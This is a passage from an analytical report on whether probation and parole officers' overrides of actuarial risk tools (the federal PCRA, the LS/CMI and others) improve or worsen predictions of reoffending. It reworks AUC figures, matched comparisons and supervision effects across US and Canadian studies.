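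Under the break-even rule from the previous section, moving people with an 11 percent arrest rate to the high level does more good than harm only if a missed arrest is more than about eight times as bad as a needless "high". For the tool's own high ratings, the ratio is about two. Some people would accept a weight of eight, especially if they are thinking of serious violence, but they would have to justify it.

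### The AUC before and after

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues compared how well the original and adjusted risk levels ranked the same people, all of whom had an override.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy grounds | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
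| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

All four differences were statistically significant at the 0.001 level, a strict threshold chosen because the sample was so large. But the differences varied greatly in size. An AUC of 0.51 is hardly better than guessing, whereas the risk levels that officers chose at their own discretion still carried a good part of the original information.

The result for discretionary overrides is the most relevant to human review, because those officers were supposed to judge the individual case. Readers can also reproduce it by hand by multiplying the number of people at each level by the published arrest rate, which gives the counts below. The totals differ by one person because the published rates are rounded.

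| Level | Original: new arrest | Original: no new arrest | Adjusted: new arrest | Adjusted: no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 507 | 6,344 | 17 | 158 |
| Low/moderate | 912 | 3,514 | 393 | 4,776 |
| Moderate | 562 | 1,357 | 675 | 3,056 |
| High | 6 | 26 | 901 | 3,252 |

The method is the same as in the ten-person example, but with about 22.3 million pairs instead of 16.

Start with the original levels:

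- Each of the 912 people arrested from low/moderate outranks the 6,344 people at low who had no arrest. That makes 5.79 million pairs.
- Each of the 562 arrested from moderate outranks the 9,858 people without an arrest at the two levels below, which adds 5.54 million.
- The six arrested from high add 0.07 million.
- Another 7.18 million pairs are ties, which count as 3.59 million.

The total is 14.99 million. Dividing it by 22.34 million pairs gives 0.67.

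After the overrides, the same steps give 0.06 million pairs for arrested people rated low/moderate, 3.33 million for those rated moderate and 7.20 million for those rated high. The 6.87 million ties count as half, adding 3.44 million. The total is now 14.03 million, which divided by 22.33 million is 0.63.

The drop occurred because more pairs were in the wrong order. The person without a new arrest was at the higher risk level in 17 percent of pairs before the overrides and 22 percent afterwards. Ties became slightly less common, so they didn't cause the drop.

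This happened because officers moved people by different amounts. If they had moved everyone up exactly one level, and there had been a spare level at the top, the order and the AUC would have stayed the same. Instead, they moved about three-quarters of the low-risk people up one level, 12 percent up two and 13.5 percent up three. That last group, roughly 920 people, went to high and so ranked above about 2,900 people who had started at low/moderate and rose only to moderate. Of all the people who started at low, 7 percent had a new arrest, compared with 21 percent of those who started at low/moderate. Moving so many people ahead would improve the ranking only if officers had picked out unusually risky people from the low group, and the lower AUC suggests that, on balance, they had not.

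The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The AUC among people with an override only tests whether officers ranked them sensibly relative to each other, so moving them all up one level would leave it unchanged, even if they had all been at the right level to begin with. The 2016 comparison of arrest rates is better evidence on whether they belonged at their new levels, and the overrides did badly in that comparison.

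### The few people whom officers moved down

In the 2020 study, people moved to the low level by discretionary overrides had a higher rate of new arrests (9.7 percent) than people moved to low/moderate (7.6 percent), the reverse of the expected order. This is because the figures include only people whose level changed. Anyone at low must have come down from a higher level, while nearly everyone at low/moderate had come up from low.

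The 175 people whom officers moved down to low risk were arrested less often than their original levels predicted. About 137 of them came from low/moderate and the rest from moderate or high. They had 17 new arrests, compared with the 35 to 40 expected at the usual rates for people with discretionary overrides who started at those levels.

The 2016 figures are consistent with this. Cohen and colleagues noted that people moved to a lower risk level had new arrests at rates close to those expected for that level, but warned that very few people were moved down. The 82 people for whom they give rates had six new arrests, compared with about 11 expected from their original levels.

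So officers may have been good at recognizing people the tool had rated too high, even though they were poor at finding people it had rated too low. The evidence is limited because it covers so few people, most of whom may appear in both studies. Officers also chose these cases themselves and may have lowered someone's risk level only when the reasons were very clear. But the finding matters for the wider argument, because someone who appealed against a risk level would usually be asking for it to be lowered.

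### Why the sex-offence rule did most of the damage

The rule for sex offences worked differently from an ordinary override. According to Cohen and colleagues, policy recommended that officers start people covered by the rule at the highest level during a thorough review, then move down anyone who did not belong there. Officers followed the first step, putting 93 percent of these people at the high level in the 2020 data, including 90 percent of those the tool had rated low.

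Once nearly everyone is at one level, the levels can't rank them. Repeating the calculation by pairs shows how different this was from the discretionary overrides:

| Type of override | Person with new arrest at the higher level | Both at the same level | Person with new arrest at the lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, original | 51.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Discretionary, adjusted | 47.4% | 30.8% | 21.8% |
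| Sex-offence policy, original | 50.9% | 30.8% | 18.3% |
| Sex-offence policy, adjusted | 6.7% | 88.8% | 4.5% |

The rule mostly created ties rather than ranking people in the wrong order. The AUC counts each tied pair as half, so a value close to 0.5 was almost inevitable.

Overriding the scores discarded useful information. Among people covered by the rule, 6.5 percent of those whom the PCRA had rated low had a new arrest within 24 months, compared with 25 percent of those rated moderate. People covered by the rule were also less likely than average to have a new arrest (13.6 percent, compared with 18.9 percent for everyone in the 2020 study), yet officers were supervising most of them at the most intensive level.

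Some officers defended the rule by arguing that general risk tools might not work for people convicted of sex offences, or that it was better to err on the side of caution. Against the first argument, Cohen and colleagues cite later research by Cohen finding that the PCRA can predict both general and violent reoffending in this group. The second argument is harder to test with these data because the concern is presumably about new sexual offences, which are much rarer than arrests overall and much more serious than most of them. The 2020 results count any new arrest, and the 2016 study's count of violent arrests combines rape and sexual assault with robbery, ordinary assault and other offences.

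Both studies also start from a person's first assessment, when the rule was for officers to be cautious and wait for more information. For many people the high level was therefore a temporary precaution, and the officer may never have believed they were likely to reoffend. It is reasonable to object that the precaution was expensive and badly targeted, but less reasonable to treat it as a failed prediction.

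When people cite the studies as evidence against human review, the fall from 0.67 to 0.63 is the fairer figure, because it reflects what happens when an official looks at a case and disagrees with the tool. The fall from 0.67 to 0.56 combines those individual judgments with a blanket rule that required officers to treat a whole category of people alike, which a computer could have applied with the same result.

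### The reasons officers gave

Cohen and colleagues were able to classify the written reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Some officers gave more than one reason. The most common were:

- substance abuse (25.1 percent)
- mental health (14.2 percent)
- noncompliance, such as breaking the rules of supervision (12.4 percent)
- a violent history or tendency to violence (12.4 percent)
- a history of sex offending (9.8 percent)
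- criminal history (9.6 percent)
- being new to supervision (9.5 percent)
- having a location monitoring condition (8.9 percent).

More than half of the reasons for overrides concerned things that the PCRA already measures, including substance abuse, noncompliance, criminal history, employment and friends who commit crimes. The authors call this double counting, because the same fact raises the score and then raises the risk level again through the override, perhaps without the officer noticing.

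An override can have a large effect. For the man with 4 points whose officer worried about his drinking, moving him to high risk is equivalent to adding at least nine points to his score, although only two of the PCRA's 15 factors concern drugs and alcohol.

Still, officers can add information about a subject the PCRA already covers. The PCRA records whether someone has a current drug or alcohol problem, but an officer may know that the problem is exceptionally severe or that the person has refused treatment. Officers' written explanations often described long-term addiction and a failure to get help. Cohen and colleagues think these officers believed that the tool gave such problems too little weight. The officers could have been right about a particular person. But if they were often right, people moved up should have had more new arrests than others at their original level, and as a group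 they didn't. Neither article gives arrest rates by stated reason, so the overrides for severe addiction could have been better or worse than the rest.

Another 36 percent of discretionary overrides cited a history of sex offending, mental health or violence, so officers could have recorded them as policy overrides. Many wrote long descriptions of someone's mental illness when they could have ticked a box. The authors suggest, though this is a guess, that officers felt a checkbox limited their professional autonomy. Whatever the motive, these records show that a legal category such as "discretionary" can be a poor guide to what the official was doing.

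Some overrides had little to do with risk. In 2016, after excluding cases with policy reasons, Cohen and colleagues found that officers cited location monitoring in 13 percent of discretionary overrides and financial penalties in 10 percent. Someone with a location monitoring condition takes up a lot of an officer's time, whether or not he is likely to commit a crime, and someone who owes fines or restitution can too. The officers seem to have used the risk level to record how much work a case would involve.

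These overrides would lower the AUC even if the officers had judged everyone's risk perfectly. Part of the drop from 0.67 to 0.63 may therefore be due to a form with only one place to record both risk and workload. An agency could fix that by recording workload separately, without limiting officers' judgment about risk.

### Why the authors would keep overrides

Cohen and colleagues concluded that officers should use overrides "sparingly and cautiously". They acknowledged that readers could take their results as an argument for banning overrides, but opposed a ban because of how officers might respond.

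An officer who could not change a low rating might ignore it and visit the person as often as she would have anyway. Or she might change the score itself by marking a doubtful factor as present. The authors cite earlier research on other agencies for these risks but don't measure them in the federal system.

Officers who can't override a score might adjust the factors behind it to get the result they want, which is a good reason to keep overrides even if most of them are mistaken. An override leaves a record of the tool's risk level, the new level and the officer's reasons. If officers adjusted the factors instead, the score would look like the tool's own prediction, and researchers would attribute the officers' errors to the formula.

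The paper also calls for research to find an ideal override rate. A rate might help managers notice an office that overrides too often, but it is a crude target. Cutting overrides from 10 percent of cases to 3 percent would limit the harm from bad ones, but it could also remove good ones, and the remaining 3 percent might be no better chosen. The federal results suggest more specific changes. An agency could stop moving whole categories of people to the top risk level, ask officers what they know that the score doesn't include, and check whether downward overrides are as accurate as they appear.

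### What has changed since 2017

The federal system has since changed its approach to sex offences. Under the old policy, people started at the high supervision level and officers were relied on to move them down later. By the time Cohen and colleagues published their 2020 article, officers had to finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a level. The new policy should remove much of the automatic placement at the high level, but it took effect after the study's data ended, and Cohen and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether officers now use overrides differently.

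However, people convicted of sex offences do not get all the benefits of a low score. In March 2020 the judiciary extended its lighter form of supervision to some people just above the lowest risk level. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *An Overview of the Expansion of Low-Risk Supervision Standards* (2023) lists the conditions, one of which excludes anyone convicted of a sex offence. A sex offence conviction therefore still counts against people at that level, but now through an eligibility rule instead of an override.

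The 2017 violence assessment has ten scored factors and sorts people into three categories, according to a 2018 overview by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Staff and probation officers developed it from a sample of 1,642 cases. It covers matters such as past violent arrests, use of weapons, gang membership and whether the current offence was a sex offence. Its AUC for new violent arrests was between 0.79 and 0.82, higher than the original PCRA's AUCs for arrests in general.

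The separate violence assessment could reduce the need for overrides, because officers who once raised someone's risk level over violence can now see an estimate of that risk. It also creates new ways to count the same factor twice. The 2018 overview still lists persistent violence, severe mental illness and sex offences as policy grounds for an override, but the violence assessment includes past violence, psychiatric hospital stays, psychiatric medication and sex offences. An officer who overrides a score on one of those grounds may be adding weight to something the tool has already counted.

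The new assessment doesn't predict violent sex offences because its developers had too little data on them. An officer who is worried about a new sexual assault still has a reason to look beyond the score, but that doesn't justify putting everyone in the group at the same level.

A search found no federal data on overrides from after July 2017. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts confirmed in a 2023 paper that officers could still override the tool's risk level, but it excluded everyone with an override from its analysis. The judiciary may well have newer figures, since Cohen and colleagues cited an internal report on override rates in 2016. Without those figures, it isn't possible to tell whether officers' overrides have improved under the new tool and the revised sex-offence policy.

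## Do override studies in other probation and youth justice systems agree?

Override studies in other systems broadly agree. Researchers in Ontario, Quebec, Ohio and Minnesota have compared people's risk levels before and after overrides. Most found that the overrides made predictions less accurate, and none found an improvement. The size of the loss is harder to determine, and there is little evidence on overrides that lower someone's risk level, because most officers rarely make them.

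The federal system's poor results could have been due to two unusual features: the blanket rule on sex offences and officers' habit of using the risk level to record workload. Agencies without those problems might have done better.

The designers of these tools also expected overrides to be useful. Most of the Canadian research concerns the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which, like the PCRA, turns points for criminal history, work, friends and similar matters into a risk level. Its designers deliberately let practitioners change that level in certain circumstances, according to *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of who gets an override in Quebec. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) calls the power to override essential to effective classification.

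### Ontario

Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied people in Ontario convicted of sexual offences and people convicted of other offences. Cohen and colleagues summarised the results in their 2020 article. Officers overrode the LS/CMI for 35.1 percent of the 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1 percent of the 24,245 others. Across both groups, they raised 14.9 percent of risk levels and lowered 1.6 percent. The adjusted levels were worse than the original ones at predicting every kind of reoffending the researchers measured.

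Sexual offences accounted for a smaller share of overrides in Ontario than in the federal system. Based on the percentages, about 670 overrides involved people convicted of sexual offences and 3,660 involved everyone else, so sexual offences made up roughly 15 percent of the total. The federal sex-offence policy accounted for 45 percent of overrides in the 2020 data. Treating sexual offences differently may have contributed to the Ontario result, but it is less likely to be the main explanation.

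In 2015 the same three researchers compared 1,692 Aboriginal people (the study's term for Indigenous people in Canada) with 24,758 others. Cohen and colleagues report that overrides significantly weakened the prediction of both general and violent reoffending in both groups. The comparison is useful because human judgment might help most when a tool suits a group badly. If the tool was developed mainly on a different population, an officer who knows the person might be able to correct for what it misses.

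The 2015 study measured prediction with a point-biserial correlation, which shows how closely risk levels track a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending. Zero means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For the ten people in the earlier example, the officer's changes to the tool's levels raise the correlation from 0.38 to 0.50, and the AUC also rises.

A statistically significant drop is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it can still be small. A correlation calculated from 24,758 people has a margin of error of only about 0.012 either way, and a comparison of two ratings of the same people is even more precise. A drop too small to matter to any probation office could therefore be statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues report the direction of these declines but not their size.

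The two Ontario results should probably also count as one. Their samples contain 26,150 and 26,450 people, and the totals would match if the 24,245 in Cohen and colleagues' summary were a misprint for 24,545.

A larger study found much the same pattern. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records on 40,539 people whom officers had assessed with Ontario's version of the tool. Officers overrode 15.4 percent of the ratings, and 94.1 percent of those overrides raised the risk level. Their use of overrides varied with the person's gender, race and offence.

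### Young people

Overrides can be much more common in youth justice. In 2016, Schmidt and colleagues studied 388 young people in Canada whom officers had assessed with the youth version of the same tool, the YLS/CMI. Officers raised the risk level of 74 percent of those who had committed sexual offences and 41.6 percent of those who had committed other offences, and did not lower anyone's. According to Cohen and colleagues, the overrides weakened predictions of violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending in both groups.

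An override rate of 74 percent makes overriding the tool the normal procedure. Raising that many people's risk levels also tends to concentrate them at the top, so their levels no longer reflect differences in risk, as happened under the federal sex-offence rule.

*Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (2023) reports an override rate of 32.5 percent among 597 young people in a metropolitan region of Quebec. Nearly all of the overrides raised the risk level, and they did not improve prediction.

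In Ohio, the risk levels adjusted by officers came closest to predicting reoffending as well as the original levels. McCafferty studied the Ohio Youth Assessment System, a separate tool, in a statewide sample of 11,008 young people. Officers overrode 7 percent of the ratings, though the rate differed between counties. Cohen and colleagues report that both the original and the adjusted levels predicted all three measures of reoffending. The adjusted levels did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

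That result doesn't rule out some harm, because a low override rate dilutes the effect. If officers override 7 percent of the people who reoffend and 7 percent of those who don't, only 13.5 percent of the pairs used to calculate the AUC include anyone with an override (1 − 0.93²). If overrides cut the AUC within those pairs from 0.70 to 0.65, the overall AUC would fall by only 0.007, which researchers could easily mistake for chance. At an override rate of 74 percent, 93 percent of pairs would include someone with an override, and the same drop within those pairs would lower the overall AUC by nearly 0.05.

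Some researchers avoid this dilution by looking only at the people with an override, which can leave a very small sample. Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, studied 1,259 young people, of whom about 136 (10.8 percent) had an override. The YLS/CMI predicted general reoffending well in the whole sample, but no better than chance among the young people with an override.

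If the finding refers to the adjusted levels, the officers may have removed the ratings' predictive value. But if the tool's original scores were also no better than chance for these 136, there was little predictive value to remove. The officers might even have recognized the cases that the tool handled badly.

The sample may also explain the result. Officers were more likely to override ratings at the upper end of the moderate level, so many of these young people probably had similar scores, which lowers the AUC. With only 136 people, of whom perhaps 40 percent reoffended, the margin of error would be about 0.10 either way, so a true AUC of 0.60 could be measured as 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

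Officers' interest in the upper end of the moderate level makes sense. A young person one point below the cut-off is hardly different from one just above it, so moving them up a level is a small adjustment. Moving someone from the bottom level to the top, as federal officers sometimes did, is a much bigger one.

### When the worry is a new sexual offence

The federal studies counted arrests of all kinds, or violent arrests as a group, so the officers might still have been good at predicting new sexual offences.

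Evidence from Minnesota makes this less likely. Before people convicted of sex offences are released, prison staff there assign them a risk level. Staff start from the score on the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool – 3 (MnSOST-3), which predicts only new sexual offences, and often override it. Duwe and Rocque, in *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, examined 650 people released in 2012 and found that the overrides made predictions of sexual reoffending significantly worse.

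New sexual offences are rare, so a sample of 650 people must include only a few. Small differences seldom reach statistical significance with so few cases, which suggests that the decline was not trivial. Its exact size would still be uncertain, and significant results from few cases tend to exaggerate the true effect.

In the 2016 Canadian youth study, overrides also weakened the YLS/CMI's prediction of sexual reoffending. The YLS/CMI is a general tool, like the PCRA, so this is some evidence against the argument that federal officers might have more to add to the PCRA than officers do to a specialist tool like the MnSOST-3. But the study was small and its subjects were teenagers, so it doesn't settle the question for adults.

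### Do officers do better when they lower a level?

Officers raised the level in about 90 percent of overrides in the 2012 Ontario study, 93 percent in the Quebec youth study and all of them in the 2016 youth study. One likely reason is that an officer will be blamed if someone on light supervision commits a serious crime, but rarely for visiting a harmless person too often.

Most people at most risk levels do not reoffend within the follow-up period. Judged only by whether people reoffended, an officer who lowered levels at random would therefore usually seem right, and one who raised them at random would usually seem wrong. A fairer test of downward overrides compares the people whom officers moved down with others who started at the same level and stayed there.

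Federal officers passed a version of that test with the 175 people they moved down to low risk. Those people had fewer than half the new arrests usual for their original risk levels. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

Quebec should be a good place to check this, because most overrides there lowered an adult's risk rating. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) covers 3,646 people on probation or released from custody, all assessed with the LS/CMI. Officers overrode 237 of the ratings (6.5 percent), lowering 144 and raising 93. Even so, Cohen and colleagues report that the AUC among those 237 people was lower after the overrides than before.

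Huq relies on this study, in which the predictions got worse even though the officers were restrained and often moved people down. That looks like strong support for him, but the AUC combines the people officers moved down with those they moved up, so it can fall even if the officers were good at moving people in one direction.

Suppose that all 144 went from high to moderate and all 93 went from moderate to high. Normally, 45 percent of people rated high reoffend, and 30 percent of those rated moderate do. In this invented case, the officers are good at recognizing people the tool has rated too high, but not people it has rated too low. Only 35 percent of the people they move down reoffend.

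| | People | Reoffended | Tool's level | Level after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down | 144 | 50 (35%) | High | Moderate |
| Moved up | 93 | 28 (30%) | Moderate | High |

The downward moves were sensible, because a group with a 35 percent reoffending rate fits better at moderate than at high. But the AUC falls from 0.52 to 0.48, because the people moved down were still slightly more likely to reoffend than the people moved up, and the overrides ranked them lower. The AUC doesn't measure whether the officers correctly identified people whose level was too high.

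So the Quebec result doesn't show that officers were bad at lowering levels. To find out, researchers would need to compare the 144 with people who started at the same level and kept it. The Ontario records would allow a bigger test, since the percentages imply about 420 downward overrides in the 2012 sample and about 370 in the 2021 sample. For now, the federal figures are the best evidence that downward overrides may be better than upward ones.

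### How strong is the overall pattern?

The table below leaves out the federal studies and puts the two overlapping Ontario samples in one row.

| Study | People | Tool | Overrides | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, 2012 and 2015 | About 26,000 adults, Ontario | LS/CMI | 16.5%, mostly up | Worse in every comparison |
| Guay and Parent, 2018 | 3,646 adults, Quebec | LS/CMI | 6.5%, mostly down | Lower AUC among people with an override |
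| Schmidt and colleagues, 2016 | 388 young people, Canada | YLS/CMI | 74% (sexual offences) and 41.6% (others), all up | Worse for violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending |
| *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* | 597 young people, Quebec | YLS/CMI | 32.5%, mostly up | No improvement |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2024 | 1,259 young people | YLS/CMI | 10.8% | No better than chance among people with an override |
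| McCafferty | 11,008 young people, Ohio | Ohio Youth Assessment System | 7% | Slightly worse, within chance |
| Duwe and Rocque | 650 people leaving prison, Minnesota | MnSOST-3 | Frequent | Significantly worse |

The 2015 Ontario results and the Minnesota result are the clearest evidence outside the federal system that overrides are associated with worse predictions. The 2024 youth result seems the most dramatic, but it comes from a small group and has several possible explanations. In Quebec, the AUC for 237 people would have a margin of error of about 0.07 if 40 percent reoffended, so a modest fall could be due to chance.

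Weak results are more convincing when they agree, and accuracy declined by some amount with overrides in six separate populations: Ontario adults, Quebec adults, the Canadian young people in the 2016 study, Ohio young people, people leaving prison in Minnesota, and people under federal supervision. If overrides made no difference and each study were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, all six would show a loss one time in 64. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, but this calculation doesn't show whether the typical loss is big enough to worry about.

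The six studies are not fully independent, because three of them come from Canada and use the LS/CMI or its youth version. Overrides might work differently with a tool that has different questions or different instructions for officers about when to depart from the score.

A few researchers also produced much of this work. Wormith co-wrote all three Ontario studies and helped develop the LS/CMI, so he had an interest in the tool's reputation. Schmidt led two of the youth studies. Orton and colleagues listed the justice ministries of Ontario and Alberta among their affiliations, and most of the federal authors worked for the agency that runs the PCRA. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and officials have no obvious reason to embarrass their own staff. The same journal, *Criminal Justice and Behavior*, also published eight of the studies, including the larger federal one, so some of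 the same editors and reviewers may have judged much of the evidence.

The evidence is also geographically narrow. Cohen and colleagues cite a Scottish study by Vaswani and Merone (2014) among earlier work on overrides but do not describe its results. All the other evidence here comes from Canada and the United States, and none of it concerns parole board decisions.

Researchers have also paid more attention to whether overrides help on average than to when they help. *Betting Against the Odds* notes that few studies have examined when practitioners override the LS/CMI. It applies a decision tree, which repeatedly splits a population into smaller groups, to records on 15,744 people in Quebec to find which kinds of people are most likely to get an override. A similar analysis of reoffending could compare overrides based on a specific new fact with those based on something already in the score.

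## Do these studies show that overrides cause worse predictions?

None of the override studies was an experiment, so the officers' risk levels could have predicted later arrests less accurately than the tool's for reasons other than bad judgment. Possible reasons include the extra supervision, how the researchers grouped people, and the use of arrests as the outcome. The two federal studies include enough detail to test most of these explanations.

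### Closer supervision could hide a good prediction

When an officer moves someone from low to high risk, supervision contacts roughly triple. If the extra contact prevents an arrest, the officer's prediction will look wrong because she acted on it. Suppose that people moved from low to high would have had an 8 percent arrest rate under light supervision, twice the usual rate for the low level, and that closer supervision halved it. Their recorded arrest rate would be 4 percent, which is about what the 2016 federal study found.

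Closer supervision could also have the opposite effect, because an officer who visits more often and talks to employers and police will notice more offences. Doleac and LaForest (2022) call the net effect of community supervision an empirical question, since supervision can bring both help and extra burdens.

Cohen and colleagues responded to this problem in 2020. They argued that effective supervision could not explain the lower rates at the higher levels, because the overall rate of new arrests among people with an override was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both figures count the same 27,480 people, and sorting them differently can't change how many had a new arrest. The figures would have matched even if supervision had prevented half of all arrests. The useful comparison would be with the rate for the same people under lighter supervision, which nobody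 observed.

According to the 2016 figures, if the officers were right about the people they moved from low to high, supervision would have had to cut those people's arrest rate from 32 percent to 4.2 percent, preventing 87 percent of their arrests. Even if these people had really belonged at low/moderate, supervision would have had to prevent about 60 percent.

Arrest rates also changed little with the amount of supervision. In 2016, Cohen and colleagues reported 1.6 contacts a month for low-risk people moved up one level, 2.1 for those moved up two and 3.1 for those moved up three. All three groups' arrest rates were within a percentage point of that of low-risk people who weren't moved. If officers had correctly picked out riskier people and supervision had hidden the difference, it would have had to offset their extra risk almost exactly at every level. It's simpler to suppose that supervision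 had little effect on arrests and that the officers' knowledge added little to the prediction.

### What trials of supervision have found

Experimental evidence suggests that the amount of supervision makes little difference for low-risk people. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a summary on a US Department of Justice website, describes a trial with 1,559 people whom a model had rated unlikely to commit serious crimes. Researchers randomly assigned about half of them to officers with caseloads of around 400. This group's contacts with officers fell by about 45 percent, but over a year the two groups did not differ significantly in new charges, in how serious the charges were, or in time to first rearrest.

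The federal system's experience is consistent with that. Cohen, Cook and Lowenkamp (2016), in *The Supervision of Low-Risk Federal Offenders*, compared low-risk people before and after a policy of having officers spend less time on them. VanBenschoten, Bentley and colleagues (2016), in *The Real-World Application of the Risk Principle*, report that contacts fell and rearrests did not rise, but acknowledge that the study did not directly test the shift in resources. Staff of the agency that made the policy wrote both articles.

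CrimeSolutions describes a Philadelphia trial that randomly assigned 447 high-risk men to intensive probation and 385 to ordinary probation. Intensive probation meant weekly meetings, monthly drug tests and prosecution of every rule violation. After a year, the two groups did not differ significantly in new charges. But the men on intensive probation were more likely to have spent time in the local jail (67.6 percent versus 55.3 percent) and to have had a hearing for a technical violation (29 percent versus 12.4 percent).

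Those jail figures point to a problem with the federal studies, because people in custody are far less likely to be arrested again. The federal studies also do not count arrests for technical violations. If closer supervision led to a man being sent back to prison for missed appointments, he could appear in the data as someone who was not rearrested. Neither federal article describes adjusting for time in custody, so upward overrides may look somewhat more mistaken than they were.

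The strongest evidence for the supervision objection comes from Georgia. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people on parole whose risk scores were near a cut-off between supervision levels. Officers raised the recommended level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941. Within three years, 55 percent of those moved to a higher level were arrested again, compared with 62 percent of those whose officers followed the tool and 63 percent of those moved to a lower level.

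A simple comparison of those rates would prove little, because the groups differed. People moved up were slightly older, had served longer in prison and had more convictions for violence, but fewer arrests for drug and property crimes. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on the random assignment of people to officers. If chance determines who gets a strict officer, people with strict and lenient officers should be alike at the start, so a later difference in arrests must come from something the officers did. They conclude that raising the level reduced new arrests, while lowering it had no significant effect.

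That would seriously challenge the usual reading of the override studies, because an override that prevents arrests makes the adjusted level look like a bad prediction. But a strict officer may also differ in how she runs meetings or responds to a failed drug test, so the benefit may not come from the higher level itself. The study is a working paper, and one of its authors works for the Georgia agency that supplied the data. The effect also seems far too small to explain the federal overrides' poor predictions. Even if supervision caused the whole gap between 62 and 55 percent, it would have prevented only about one arrest in nine.

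### The matched comparison

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues also compared people with overrides to similar people without them, using propensity score matching. They estimated each person's chance of getting an override from PCRA scores, age, race, sex and federal district, then paired people who got one with people who had about the same chance but didn't. The matching produced 25,180 pairs, and the average PCRA score was 6.49 in one group and 6.46 in the other.

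The groups were well balanced after matching, but the researchers then compared people at the same *final* level, which undid the balance. The override group was bound to look safer, because people who reached the high level through an override had usually scored low, low/moderate or moderate, while people at that level without an override had scored 13 or more.

Cohen and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.43, which means the odds of arrest (the chance of an arrest divided by the chance of no arrest) were 57 percent lower for people with an override than for people at the same final level without one. They took this as a sign that the officers' fears had not come true.

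The odds ratio would have been well below 1 even if overrides had no effect. If people moved to high had new arrests at the same rate as matched people who started at the same level and stayed there, about 17 percent of them would have had an arrest, compared with about 39 percent of the matched people whom the tool had rated high. The odds ratio at the high level would then be about 0.31, solely because lower-scoring people had been given a higher label. The published results imply an actual ratio of 0.36.

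A fairer comparison uses the tool's original level for both groups. Cohen and colleagues do not list arrest rates for the matched people without overrides, but their regression results allow an estimate. For the comparison covering all overrides, the odds of arrest were 0.06 at the low level, 3.56 times that at low/moderate, and 6.71 times that at moderate. Dividing each odds by one plus itself gives estimated arrest rates of 5.7, 17.6 and 28.7 percent.

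The 0.06 is rounded from a value between 0.055 and 0.065, so the table below gives ranges. The same arithmetic works for the separate matched groups for discretionary and sex-offence overrides. All these estimates are approximate, partly because the rates for people with overrides include some people for whom the researchers found no match.

| Override and tool's level | New arrest within 24 months, with override | Matched people without override (estimated) |
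|---|---|---|
| Any override: low | 7.0% | 5.2–6.1% |
| Any override: low/moderate | 18.7% | 16.4–18.8% |
| Any override: moderate | 27.9% | 27.0–30.4% |
| Discretionary: low | 7.4% | 6.1–7.0% |
| Discretionary: low/moderate | 20.6% | 16.3–18.4% |
| Discretionary: moderate | 29.3% | 25.4–28.2% |
| Sex-offence policy: low and low/moderate | 10.7% | 10.3–11.1% |
| Sex-offence policy: moderate | 25.0% | 29.7–31.5% |

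By this measure, people with overrides had roughly the same overall arrest rate as similar people without them. The overrides may have carried little information about risk, or they may have carried some, but closer supervision offset its effect on arrest rates.

The results differ by type of override, though. People with discretionary overrides had higher rates of new arrests than their matches at all three levels, by roughly one to three percentage points. People covered by the sex-offence rule had about the same rate as their matches or a lower one. So officers using their own judgment seem to have picked out people who were slightly riskier than their scores suggested.

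Discretionary overrides still lowered the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63, probably because officers moved people too far, which can happen even when they are right that someone is riskier than their score. Low-risk people with discretionary overrides had a 7.4 percent arrest rate, a little above normal for their level but less than half the rate of matched people at low/moderate. Officers nevertheless moved all of them up, some by two or three levels.

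### Officers may have been worried about something else

An officer might accept all of this and say she was thinking about how bad a new crime would be, not how likely it was. VanBenschoten and colleagues agree that likely harm should affect supervision, and they show that people at the same PCRA level differed greatly in the harm they were likely to do. When the Administrative Office added a violence assessment, it could divide people at the low/moderate level into three groups, whose rates of new arrest for violent crime were 2, 8 and 16 percent.

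So a perceptive officer could have been right to move some people at that level up. But the 2016 figures suggest that officers mostly didn't find them. Among people the tool rated low/moderate, 2.7 percent of those moved to high had a new violent arrest within a year, compared with 2.2 percent of those whose level stayed the same. About 31 of the people moved up were arrested, when 25 would be expected at the 2.2 percent rate, and that difference could easily be chance. At the moderate level, both rates were 5.3 percent.

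The test is weakest for people whom officers moved from low to high. Only seven or eight of them were arrested for violence, a rate of 0.6 percent, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. These people might have had twice the normal risk of violence without the study detecting it, but their risk could not have been anywhere near that of the people the tool rated high, whose violent arrest rate was 8.7 percent.

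The federal studies also can't show whether officers foresaw new sexual offences, and the Minnesota evidence on that point is about different staff and a different tool. But federal policy told officers to override the PCRA when they thought it had misjudged someone's risk of recidivism, so new arrests are a fair test of that policy, even if some officers had a different aim.

Policing could also make the tool look better than it is. The PCRA counts past arrests, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have both higher scores and more new arrests. The score will then seem accurate partly because the same policing raised both. A probation officer who correctly judged that a man from a less closely watched area was committing crimes would seem wrong if he was never arrested.

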